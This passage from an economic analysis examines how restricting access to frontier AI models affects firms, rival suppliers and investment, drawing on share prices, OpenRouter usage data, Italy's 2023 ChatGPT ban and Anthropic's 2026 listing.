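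This is good news for firms without access, because some skilled people displaced by the model turned to those firms' products. In the two-firm example, the outsider only lost from its rival's advantage. The effect per person is small, since researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code found about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Part of that decline may continue a trend that began in 2025.

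Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, largely because newcomers, people without any credits in 2024, reported about four times as many flaws as before. Established researchers may have moved to avoid these newcomers as much as to avoid Mythos. It is unknown whether they lost income by moving, because Mosk has no data on what they earned.

### Security companies and their share prices

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were the only specialist security companies among the named launch partners. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and Palo Alto's nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, which concluded that it was better to be an Anthropic partner than to be left out. CrowdStrike traded at $445.70 during the next day's session, according to AlphaStreet's *CrowdStrike Holdings Shares Jump 5.3%* (2026).

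CrowdStrike's shares lost their whole gain within two days. They fell 7.5% on 9 April to close at $394.68, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The reported percentages imply a close of about $399 on the day before the announcement. Palo Alto fell 3.9% on 9 April. Among security companies that Anthropic had not named, Zscaler lost 11.4%, Cloudflare 8.6% and SentinelOne 5.4%, although the broader market rose.

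The announcement contained several pieces of news at once, so the first move cannot simply be read as the value of access, or the second as a change of mind. Investors learned that a model could do some of the work that security companies charge for, which is bad for all those companies. They also learned that two of the companies had the model, which is good for those two, and that Anthropic did not plan to sell it generally, which delayed the threat to the rest. The overnight gains before 8 April also followed news of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran (Inshorts, *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership*, 2026).

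The same shares had fallen on news about AI capability before any access list existed. CrowdStrike fell 7% and Palo Alto 6% in late March, when the press first reported that Mythos existed. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributed the sell-off to fears that the model would reduce demand for traditional security services. In February, after Anthropic launched a security tool called Claude Code Security, CrowdStrike lost nearly 17% in four days, Zscaler 11%, Palo Alto 8.6% and SentinelOne 6%, according to Webull.

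Comparing the two sell-offs gives a rough idea of what access might have been worth. In February the two future partners fell by about 13% on average, and Zscaler and SentinelOne by 8.5%. On 9 April the partners fell by 5.7% and the other two by 8.4%. This is consistent with investors thinking that access gave the partners some protection. But the comparison covers only two companies on each side and sets four days in February against one in April. Analysts also had doubts about Zscaler, and either Zscaler or SentinelOne could have been among the unnamed organisations with access. A proper event study, which compares share-price moves around a dated event with the moves expected without it, would need an announcement that changed who had the model but told investors nothing new about what it could do.

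Companies' efforts to get access are better evidence that they valued it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview for two months before Anthropic widened the programme in June to more than 200 companies and governments. This lobbying resembles the competition for import licences that Krueger described, though Axios did not report what it cost. Firms with access may not keep their advantage for long. Webull pointed out that the same models could eventually automate services that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto now sell.

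### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An earlier case separates the effect of access from that of capability more cleanly, because firms lost a model whose abilities they already knew. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Service resumed on 28 April. Few people had expected the ban, and the authority's reasons were not economic, so the affected firms had not caused it.

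*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industries. It then compared firms in information and professional services, where ChatGPT could help with many tasks, with firms in other industries. During the ban, the exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than the matched firms' performance would predict. Part of that gap comes from the comparison group, because exposed firms outside Italy outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7% over the same period. Within Italy, the estimates imply that exposed firms trailed the others by only about 4%.

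Young and small Italian firms also lost about 7% relative to older and larger ones, while the overall market did not move significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues infer that a cheap, general tool had been helping newcomers compete, and that the ban protected established companies from them. If they are right, a restriction can shift value between firms without moving the market index, and small companies may have the most to lose from being cut off, although Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large.

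The effect seems too large to come from four weeks without a chatbot alone, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit and a month of lower productivity should barely reduce it. The exposed firms' shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation, in which case most of the loss reflects fear of future bans rather than the ban itself. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, so unrelated news about a few of them could have affected it. The researchers also checked a day in 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy. The exposed firms' shares fell no more than others that day, which suggests that they do not generally react more strongly to bad news about Italy.

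Evidence from workers is less dramatic. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They found no significant change in the Italians' overall output over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Less experienced programmers produced more, and project owners accepted more of their work, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code whose errors they could not recognise. Experienced programmers resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects.

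*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an earlier version of the same research published in April 2023, reached a very different conclusion. It studied about 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries, and reported that the Italians' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The fall disappeared in the later version, which used more users and a different measure of output. That is a reason to be careful with first estimates of the effects of any sudden restriction, including those for Mythos.

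Financial analysts provide a neater comparison, since analysts in Milan and London may cover the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast for a given firm in a given month. In a later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they ran the analysts' writing through AI-text detectors and found that those in Italy were using less AI. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened too, a sign that investors were less well informed.

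Italians could easily get around the ban by disguising their location with a virtual private network, and searches for such services jumped. The programming assistant GitHub Copilot also stayed available. A company that is not on the access list for Mythos has no such workaround, and in April it had no equal substitute. The Italian results for programmers and analysts therefore probably understate what a firm loses when it cannot get a model it relies on.

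### Banks without Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. In the United States and Britain, the first warnings from central banks concerned the danger of Anthropic's Mythos model itself. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell raised it with the heads of the largest American banks. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was also worried about who had access to the model. Its president, Joachim Nagel, called in a speech in Rome on 21 April, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (2026), for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", as Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

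His colleague Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, gave a more practical reason in an interview Becker reported for Reuters on 29 April. The banks he had met knew about the threat, but without the model they could not test which of their weaknesses it would find. He wanted the European Commission and national governments to ask Anthropic or Washington to share the technology, and warned that companies might come to depend on state help to get it. By then, unnamed sources had told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon.

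Neither official estimated the harm, and the CVE records don't help to estimate it. Mosk's data include no disclosed flaws for JPMorganChase, Citigroup or Goldman Sachs, before or after the launch. Banks write much of their software for their own use and have little reason to publish its flaws, so an outsider cannot tell how many JPMorganChase found with Mythos.

European banks got some of the benefit indirectly. Those that run Microsoft's or Cisco's products receive these companies' repairs, whoever found the flaws. But they could not use the same tool to search their own systems, some of which are decades old. An approved bank may therefore be able to meet a given security standard more cheaply, like the approved firm in the two-firm example.

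Supervisors can unintentionally widen that difference by demanding the same protection from banks with and without the model. The European Central Bank called in the banks it supervises to discuss Mythos on 25 May. According to ActuIA's *The ECB Calls Its Banks on Mythos*, the central bank can require them to test their defences and fix any weaknesses they find, but it cannot give them the model, and the EU's law on digital resilience in finance does not require anyone else to provide it.

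## Do restrictions send customers and capital to rival suppliers?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, their users immediately needed another model. Chinese developers seemed likely to gain because the American order did not apply to them. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, were listed in Hong Kong, and a month later Zhipu raised about $4 billion from investors. But several other things had happened to Zhipu by then, and usage records from June show a much smaller shift of customers than its share price suggests.

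### Zhipu's share price

The order reached Anthropic early on Saturday morning, Hong Kong time, so investors there could first react on Monday 15 June. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% that day and closed 33% higher at HK$1,457, according to 财闻's *智谱，单日市值涨超1600亿港元* (2026). MiniMax's rose 7.4%. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) quoted Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, as saying "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

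But investors had other reasons to buy. Hours before the order, Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that Zhipu had closed on Friday 45% below its peak of 29 May. Some early investors would be free to sell from 8 July, when a six-month lock-up expired, and the company had just announced plans to issue more shares in Shanghai. A share that falls that far in two weeks can also recover quickly, and Zhipu was still 27% below its peak on Monday evening. Over the weekend the company had announced GLM-5.2, its strongest model so far, and promised to make it freely available within days. Quartz reported that on Monday JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Bank of America began covering both companies with a recommendation to buy.

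The order did not cover MiniMax either, so if it helped Chinese developers in general, both shares should have risen. News about each company probably explains most of the 25-point difference between them. MiniMax's 7.4% does not isolate the order's effect either. Bank of America recommended the share on the same day that JPMorgan downgraded it and cut its price target from HK$1,100 to HK$400, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被禁，智谱却涨疯了* (2026).

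The effects of the order and the launch of GLM-5.2 are also hard to separate in principle, because part of Monday's gain may have depended on both. A new model is worth more to its maker while the strongest competitor is off the market. Zhipu presented its model as the answer to the shutdown, saying that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time". Brokers mostly gave reasons specific to the company. In 财联社's *Anthropic模型下线引爆AI替代潮，智谱盘中一度涨超13%* (2026), the investment bank CICC rated GLM-5.2's programming on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, and JPMorgan noted that Zhipu had doubled its API prices that year while its business kept growing.

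Zhipu's share price was unusually easy to move. Only 11.74 million of its roughly 445 million shares traded freely before 8 July, according to 袁 (2026), in *智谱配售计划引关注*. Those shares were worth about HK$13 billion at Friday's price, so a modest amount of buying could have produced Monday's rise of more than HK$160 billion in the company's market value.

Zhipu's shares kept part of their gain after Fable 5 returned on 1 July, which suggests that the model's absence was not the only reason for the rally. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that the shares touched HK$2,980 in the week of 22 June and closed at HK$2,174 on the 24th. By 7 July they had fallen to about HK$1,610, which was 26% lower than two weeks before but still 47% above the last close before the order. The fall could reflect Fable 5's return, but it also came just before the lock-up expired and after reports that Zhipu was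 planning to sell shares. Investors who kept their shares may have expected Washington to impose another restriction, or may have liked GLM-5.2 on its merits.

The rally let Zhipu raise more money by selling shares. On 13 July it completed a sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion for research and expansion, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314.11亿港元* (2026). At the price of 12 June, the same shares would have raised HK$21.7 billion. Some of the extra HK$10 billion can be credited to the order, but nobody can say how much, because investors were keen on Chinese AI more generally at the time. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX, which sells nothing that could replace Fable 5, sought HK$7.1 billion in the same week.

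Zhipu also kept raising money after the gain had disappeared. In September it sold another 22 million shares at HK$714, 35% below the price before the order, and issued about $3 billion of convertible bonds, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). The order may have made Zhipu's capital cheaper for a few weeks, but the company could evidently raise billions without it.

### What customers used during the suspension

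The most detailed public record of customers' choices comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of tokens among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, up from less than 1.2% in late 2024, according to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, an investor note written four days after the order. UBS cited the increase to show how quickly demand can shift.

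The two percentages are shares of different totals. The 1.2% appears to come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which measured Chinese open-weight models' share of all OpenRouter traffic, not just the top ten. Most of the rise also came before the order. In some weeks of 2025, Chinese open-weight models already had nearly 30% of all tokens. By 22 November 2026, Chinese models had been ahead for 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their lead began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

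The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked OpenRouter's traffic before and during the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's share of tokens was 19.1% in the week before the model's release, 20.7% in the release week, and 17.7% and 17.6% in the next two weeks, when the model was unavailable. The post concludes that Zhipu's GLM models gained the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from the release week, but only 1.5 points from the week before it. Compared with that earlier week, Anthropic handled about 23% more tokens, because total traffic grew by a third. Over the same period, DeepSeek's share fell by 6.8 points and Google's by 3.2, although neither company's models were restricted.

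The post lists GLM's share before the order as zero, but its own daily counts show about 63 billion tokens a day for GLM, or nearly 2% of the total. The shares of its eight vendors also add up to almost 100% in the first week, which leaves no room for Qwen or Kimi, so the post probably counts only the most popular models.

The daily counts offer a better test, because Fable 5 became unavailable three days before GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter. From 13 to 15 June, customers had neither model, and their use of Zhipu's older model fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day. Two of those days fell on a weekend, but Monday was below average too. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 became available, and 600 billion on 17 June, then settled at around 330 billion a day. The loss of Fable 5 alone therefore did not visibly increase use of Zhipu's models. The new, cheap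 model did attract customers, though some might not have tried it if Fable 5 had still been available.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. More customers would probably switch to rival suppliers if they lost a model they had relied on for a year.

American developers' share of OpenRouter traffic kept falling after the suspension ended. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of tokens in the week of 19 January 2026 and 23% in the week of 20 July, when both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale. Traffic to these developers' models still almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but total traffic grew even faster.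 The nineteen-day suspension in June had little to do with their loss of share.

Token counts also overstate the American companies' losses, because tokens from Chinese models are much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50. By late November, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter says that it is not the whole market, and its customers can change models more easily than most.

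Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and then rebounded, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). The company's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. In August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 companies using the payments firm Ramp spent on Anthropic's products. Analysts and investors attributed this first to the model's price and second to political uncertainty. Many customers who avoided Fable 5 were buying Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and others were going to OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had grown 35% since the start of the quarter. Customers leaving a restricted American model can therefore switch to another American model, unless the government restricts those as well.

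In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that government actions could cost it revenue and damage customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely the losses are.

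### What investors feared from DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The comparison suggests which companies investors expect to suffer when a substitute for a frontier model appears.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
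| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |

The American market as a whole fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek reported very low training costs for R1 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and offered no such saving, so it was mainly bad news for companies selling similar models.

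These returns are simple price changes, not adjusted for what the shares would have done anyway. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga warns that such news could have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them. The futures on Anthropic and OpenAI trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. Zhipu also had its own problems, since the lock-up had expired a week earlier and it had issued its new shares two days before the period began.

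Even so, Zhipu's two-day fall in July was more than enough to cancel a gain the size of the one on 15 June. Any supplier outside the restriction can fill the gap left by a restricted model, so the first to do so may soon face a competitor. Competition between these suppliers then passes much of the benefit to customers.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi hardly suffered from Kimi K3, although each makes open-weight models. Taboga attributes this to their also owning cloud services, devices or popular applications, which let them earn money from AI whoever makes the best model. Large American companies have the same protection. Customers buy a working service, which includes enough computers to answer them quickly and connections to their other software, neither of which comes with downloaded weights.

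Moonshot ran into this problem within days of releasing Kimi K3, when it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A small supplier might be unable to absorb thousands of customers after a sudden American restriction, and larger American rivals could then pick up many of them. This only partly protects American developers, though. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A developer's distribution is also worth less when the government forbids it to supply its best model.

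### National AI programmes

Governments can respond to the risk of losing access by funding their own AI capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June order turned a theoretical risk into a real one, because businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

Few countries could train a frontier model, however. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper steps, such as negotiating guaranteed access, sharing facilities with neighbouring countries and running open-weight models on domestic computers. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a European government that wants to depend less on the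 United States could end up relying on models from China.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that broad or unpredictable American limits would push allies to build their own capacity or turn to China. It expects Europe to bargain first for better terms within the American system, because European countries lack cheap energy, a single capital market and cloud companies as large as America's. The cloud analyst David Linthicum said in Fortune (2026) that China had its own models but Europe had no real answer.

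Clear examples of governments committing public money because of the order are hard to find. Six months is a short time to change a national budget, and governments can easily present older plans as a response to the latest crisis. Signed contracts for computers, or money that a parliament has approved on top of earlier plans, would be much better evidence than an announcement. China's investment funds and computing vouchers were in place before June, so its spending is not clear evidence of a response to the order. The clearest example of new money so far is the capital that Zhipu raised from private investors.

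### Resale to blocked regions

Excluded customers may also get the original product through a reseller in a permitted country, who can open accounts, pass on their requests and charge them a markup for the scarce access. The developer still earns its normal price. The blocked users have less reason to switch to a local rival, and the developer's records show their purchases as sales to the reseller's country.

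Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this trade's size, but an accusation by Anthropic suggests that companies can get around regional bans. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange some 16 million messages with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was to train competing models, so the figures do not show how many ordinary Chinese customers buy access in the same way. They also do not show how many of the accounts came from resellers.

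How easily customers can resell access depends on the type of restriction. Resale is easiest under a regional ban, because a few thousand extra accounts are hard to spot among millions of legitimate ones. Approved Mythos users take a greater risk if they resell, because Anthropic knows who they are and can remove them from the list. During the June shutdown, customers had no access to resell.

### Does limiting access protect developers from copying?

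Restrictions look costly for the developer so far, but they may also protect its revenue. To distil a model, a competitor trains its own model on a large number of the original's answers, so denying it access should slow copying. UBS calls distillation a key risk for frontier developers, whose lead may be temporary if foreign rivals can reproduce their models.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a month until its model is copied and 20 a month afterwards. If copying takes six months, it earns 720 in the first year. Banning customers who provide a tenth of its income cuts the monthly figures to 90 and 18, so the developer still earns 720 if the ban delays copying by one month. Banning customers who provide half of its income leaves it with only 600, even if no copy appears all year. A ban on the firms most likely to copy can therefore make commercial sense, but a short access list or an order covering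 all foreigners probably cannot be justified by the delay in copying alone.

Some evidence suggests that distillation works. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. The strongest results later reported for Kimi K3 were in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data, and no court or regulator has ruled on the accusation.

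A joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 provides similar evidence. The model came close to the best American ones on most office work, but was much weaker at cyberattack, where developers restrict access most. In 41 tasks, it never ran code of its choice on a target, while the best closed models did so in about 20, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Public versions of American models refuse many such requests, so a model trained to copy them would have had few good answers to learn from. Moonshot may also have cared less about cyberattack, or found it harder to teach.

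Copying probably has technical limits even without a ban. Taboga points out that a model trained on another's answers learns what to do when everything goes well, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1%, that is about 10% for a ten-step task and 63% for a hundred-step task. Developers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material for a copier, without losing customers.

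Anthropic's ban on sales in China did not prevent access either. It made access harder, but the alleged copying took place while the ban was in force. Restricting the newest models would not have stopped last summer's Chinese releases. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Both companies must have relied mainly on their own work and on older models, which the June order left on sale.

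## Do restrictions reduce investment in frontier models?

A developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it. If a restriction delays sales, or creates a risk that the government will stop them, the developer may spend less on its next model, and investors may charge it more for capital. Chipmakers and data-centre owners would then sell less. Anthropic is the best test so far because its two newest models were unavailable for nineteen days in June, and it then published its accounts in October and sold shares to the public in November.

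### What a delay does to expected profit

Suppose a model costs 8 to train and earns a margin of 1 a month for 12 months, until a newer model replaces it. The developer makes a profit of 12 − 8 = 4. If a government review delays the launch by a month and the newer model still arrives on the original date, the developer has only 11 months of sales and its profit falls to 3. The delay reduces sales by a twelfth but profit by a quarter, because the training cost is unchanged.

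If there is also a 10% chance that an order stops all sales of the finished model, the expected margin falls to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and the expected profit to 1.9, less than half of the original 4. The developer would still train this model, but it might give up one that cost 10.5 to train, which would earn 1.5 without the restriction and lose 0.6 on average with it. The US Congressional Budget Office uses much the same reasoning to model how many new drugs companies will develop.

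These results depend on the fixed end date. If the newer model also arrives a month late, the developer still gets its 12 months of sales and loses only the return on its money during the wait. At a cost of capital of 1% a month, that loss is about 0.12, so the profit is 3.9 instead of 3. With the 10% chance of losing all sales, the profit is about 2.7 instead of 1.9.

A wait that applies to every developer is closer to this second case, because it delays the replacements too. The June order was closer to the first case because it named one developer. Chinese open-weight models also keep the end date fixed, because the American framework does not cover them.

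Losing all sales is much harsher than anything that has happened so far. Nineteen days without Fable 5 would cost the developer in the example about 0.6, so a 10% chance of another suspension that long has an expected cost of only 0.06. That would hardly change a developer's plans. Any large effect on investment must therefore come from fear of repeated suspensions or of one lasting many months.

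Developers may also keep investing when the profit on a new model looks poor. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If skipping a generation would cost a developer 3 in lost sales of its other products, it would train even the model with an expected loss of 0.6. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders who worry about political risk can sell their shares but cannot make the company spend less.

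### Why lasting limits might cut spending

In its June note, UBS argued that lasting limits could weaken developers' incentive to train more capable models, especially if each new ability risked another intervention. About half of the demand for AI computing comes from training, so a cut in training would hurt chipmakers. If developers cut training by a fifth and nothing replaced it, total demand would fall by about a tenth, though they would probably use some of the spare chips to serve customers.

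UBS did not expect this. It doubted that the restrictions would last, and thought any harm to the chip sector would be marginal unless the restrictions were broader or lasted longer than markets expected.

The bank also noted that the order reportedly kept British- and Canadian-born researchers in the United States from working on frontier models, which the example leaves out. If such rules lasted, some of them might move to laboratories abroad, which would raise the cost of training a model in America and lower it elsewhere. Investment might then move abroad as well as shrink, but few foreign developers could absorb much of it. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*, France's Mistral had raised around $4 billion in total, compared with $161 billion for Anthropic and $186 billion for OpenAI.

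In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research and said OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, but at the government's request. The delay is weak evidence about investment, because OpenAI must have paid for the training before these events.

### Why returns might rise instead

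A restriction that holds back competing models can also make a frontier model more profitable. In the example, the monthly margin would have to rise by 21% to offset the delay and the 10% risk and bring profit back to 4. A developer might be able to raise its margin that much if its rivals were also waiting for approval. But Anthropic charges no more for its restricted model than for its public one.

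Governments could also restore the original profit by buying the models under a contract worth 2.1, payable whether or not the public got access. Bobby Molavi, a partner at Goldman Sachs, wondered in the Miami Herald article whether AI developers would become "hybrid consumer, enterprise and state-funded defense contractors".

A government that can restrict a developer's sales may not be a reliable customer, though. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. OpenAI or Google might benefit from government demand that Anthropic could not count on.

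Protection from copying would have to be strong to have the same effect. With a 10% risk of losing everything, the developer needs 13.3 months of sales to earn 4, so in the 11-month case the restriction would have to delay copies and replacements by more than two months. The Chinese releases of last summer came within weeks of Fable 5, so there is little reason to expect an access list to cause such a delay.

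### A forecast before and after the order

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the estimates a forecasting company made for Anthropic before the order with those it made on 18 June. The main figures are medians, and the forecaster gave each range in parentheses an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| | Before the order | 18 June |
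|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion ($58–145 billion) | $93 billion ($58–149 billion) |
| Market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion–1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion–1.84 trillion) |
| Listing date | 20 December 2026 (September 2026–May 2027) | 15 December 2026 (September 2026–April 2028) |
| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

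The order left the median forecasts almost unchanged but lowered the bottom of the valuation range by 16%. FutureSearch attributed the slight rise in the median valuation to SpaceX's successful stock market listing, which had raised the prices investors would pay for very large technology companies. Expected revenue changed little because Anthropic's programming tool, its fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not cover.

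FutureSearch expected any delay to Anthropic's listing to come from disclosure. The company would have to describe the order to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, and one extra round of questions from the regulator could push the listing into 2027.

After the Commerce Department lifted the order, FutureSearch ran the forecasts again. The low end of the valuation range recovered three-quarters of its loss, to about $720 billion, and the latest plausible listing date moved from April 2028 into 2027. FutureSearch expected part of the damage to remain because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

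These figures are one forecaster's judgements, not a measure of what investors believed. The July figures are not an independent check on the June ones, because the same forecaster had already predicted that a reversal would undo most of the damage.

Anthropic has so far done better than the June forecast predicted. Fable 5 came back three weeks before the median date, and the listing came four weeks early. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's investor's guide based largely on the final prospectus, reports that annualised revenue reached about $81 billion by the end of October, after rising by $10 billion that month. At that pace, it would pass the $93 billion forecast for May 2027 before the end of this year. The forecast's error about ordinary growth may therefore turn out to be larger than the effect it attributed to the order.

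### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that an American company must make before it first sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. According to Zhou, it warns that restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or extend to other models. In the example above, longer or broader restrictions would affect investment most. The filing also says that people of some nationalities may need official permission to see Anthropic's technology or source code, even inside the United States, and that the company's compliance measures have not always worked. A developer may therefore face continuing costs for checks and licences as well as lost sales.

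The filing's warning of "material revenue losses" concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon rather than the export controls. In February, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, and the warning refers to that decision and to Trump's order to federal agencies, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was still in court when the filing appeared, while the export controls had ended almost four months earlier. Investors who valued Anthropic lower because of political risk may have been reacting mainly to the Pentagon dispute.

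### The third quarter

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed after the order, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $16.96 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. These figures come from an amended filing described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

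The timing of the slowdown does not fit the suspension well, because almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Annualised revenue grew by about $9 billion a month between May and July, even though Fable 5 was unavailable for most of June. Over the next two months, with Fable 5 back on sale, it grew by only about $3 billion a month. These comparisons are rough because the May and July figures lack exact dates. The suspension could also have had a delayed effect if customers spent the summer moving their work to other suppliers.

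The slowdown has other plausible causes. Mowshowitz blamed customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, strong competition from OpenAI and the terms on which Anthropic keeps Fable users' data. He also noted claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, pointed out that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use, so falling token prices directly reduce that revenue. He also thought the period of very fast growth from programming tools was ending.

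Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Neither cost suggests that the company was cutting back. It paid the higher short-term prices because it wanted more capacity than its long-term contracts supplied.

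### The November listing

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the offer from 825 million to 980 million shares, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The sale raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic and the rest for its founders. The first trade the next day was at $111.50.

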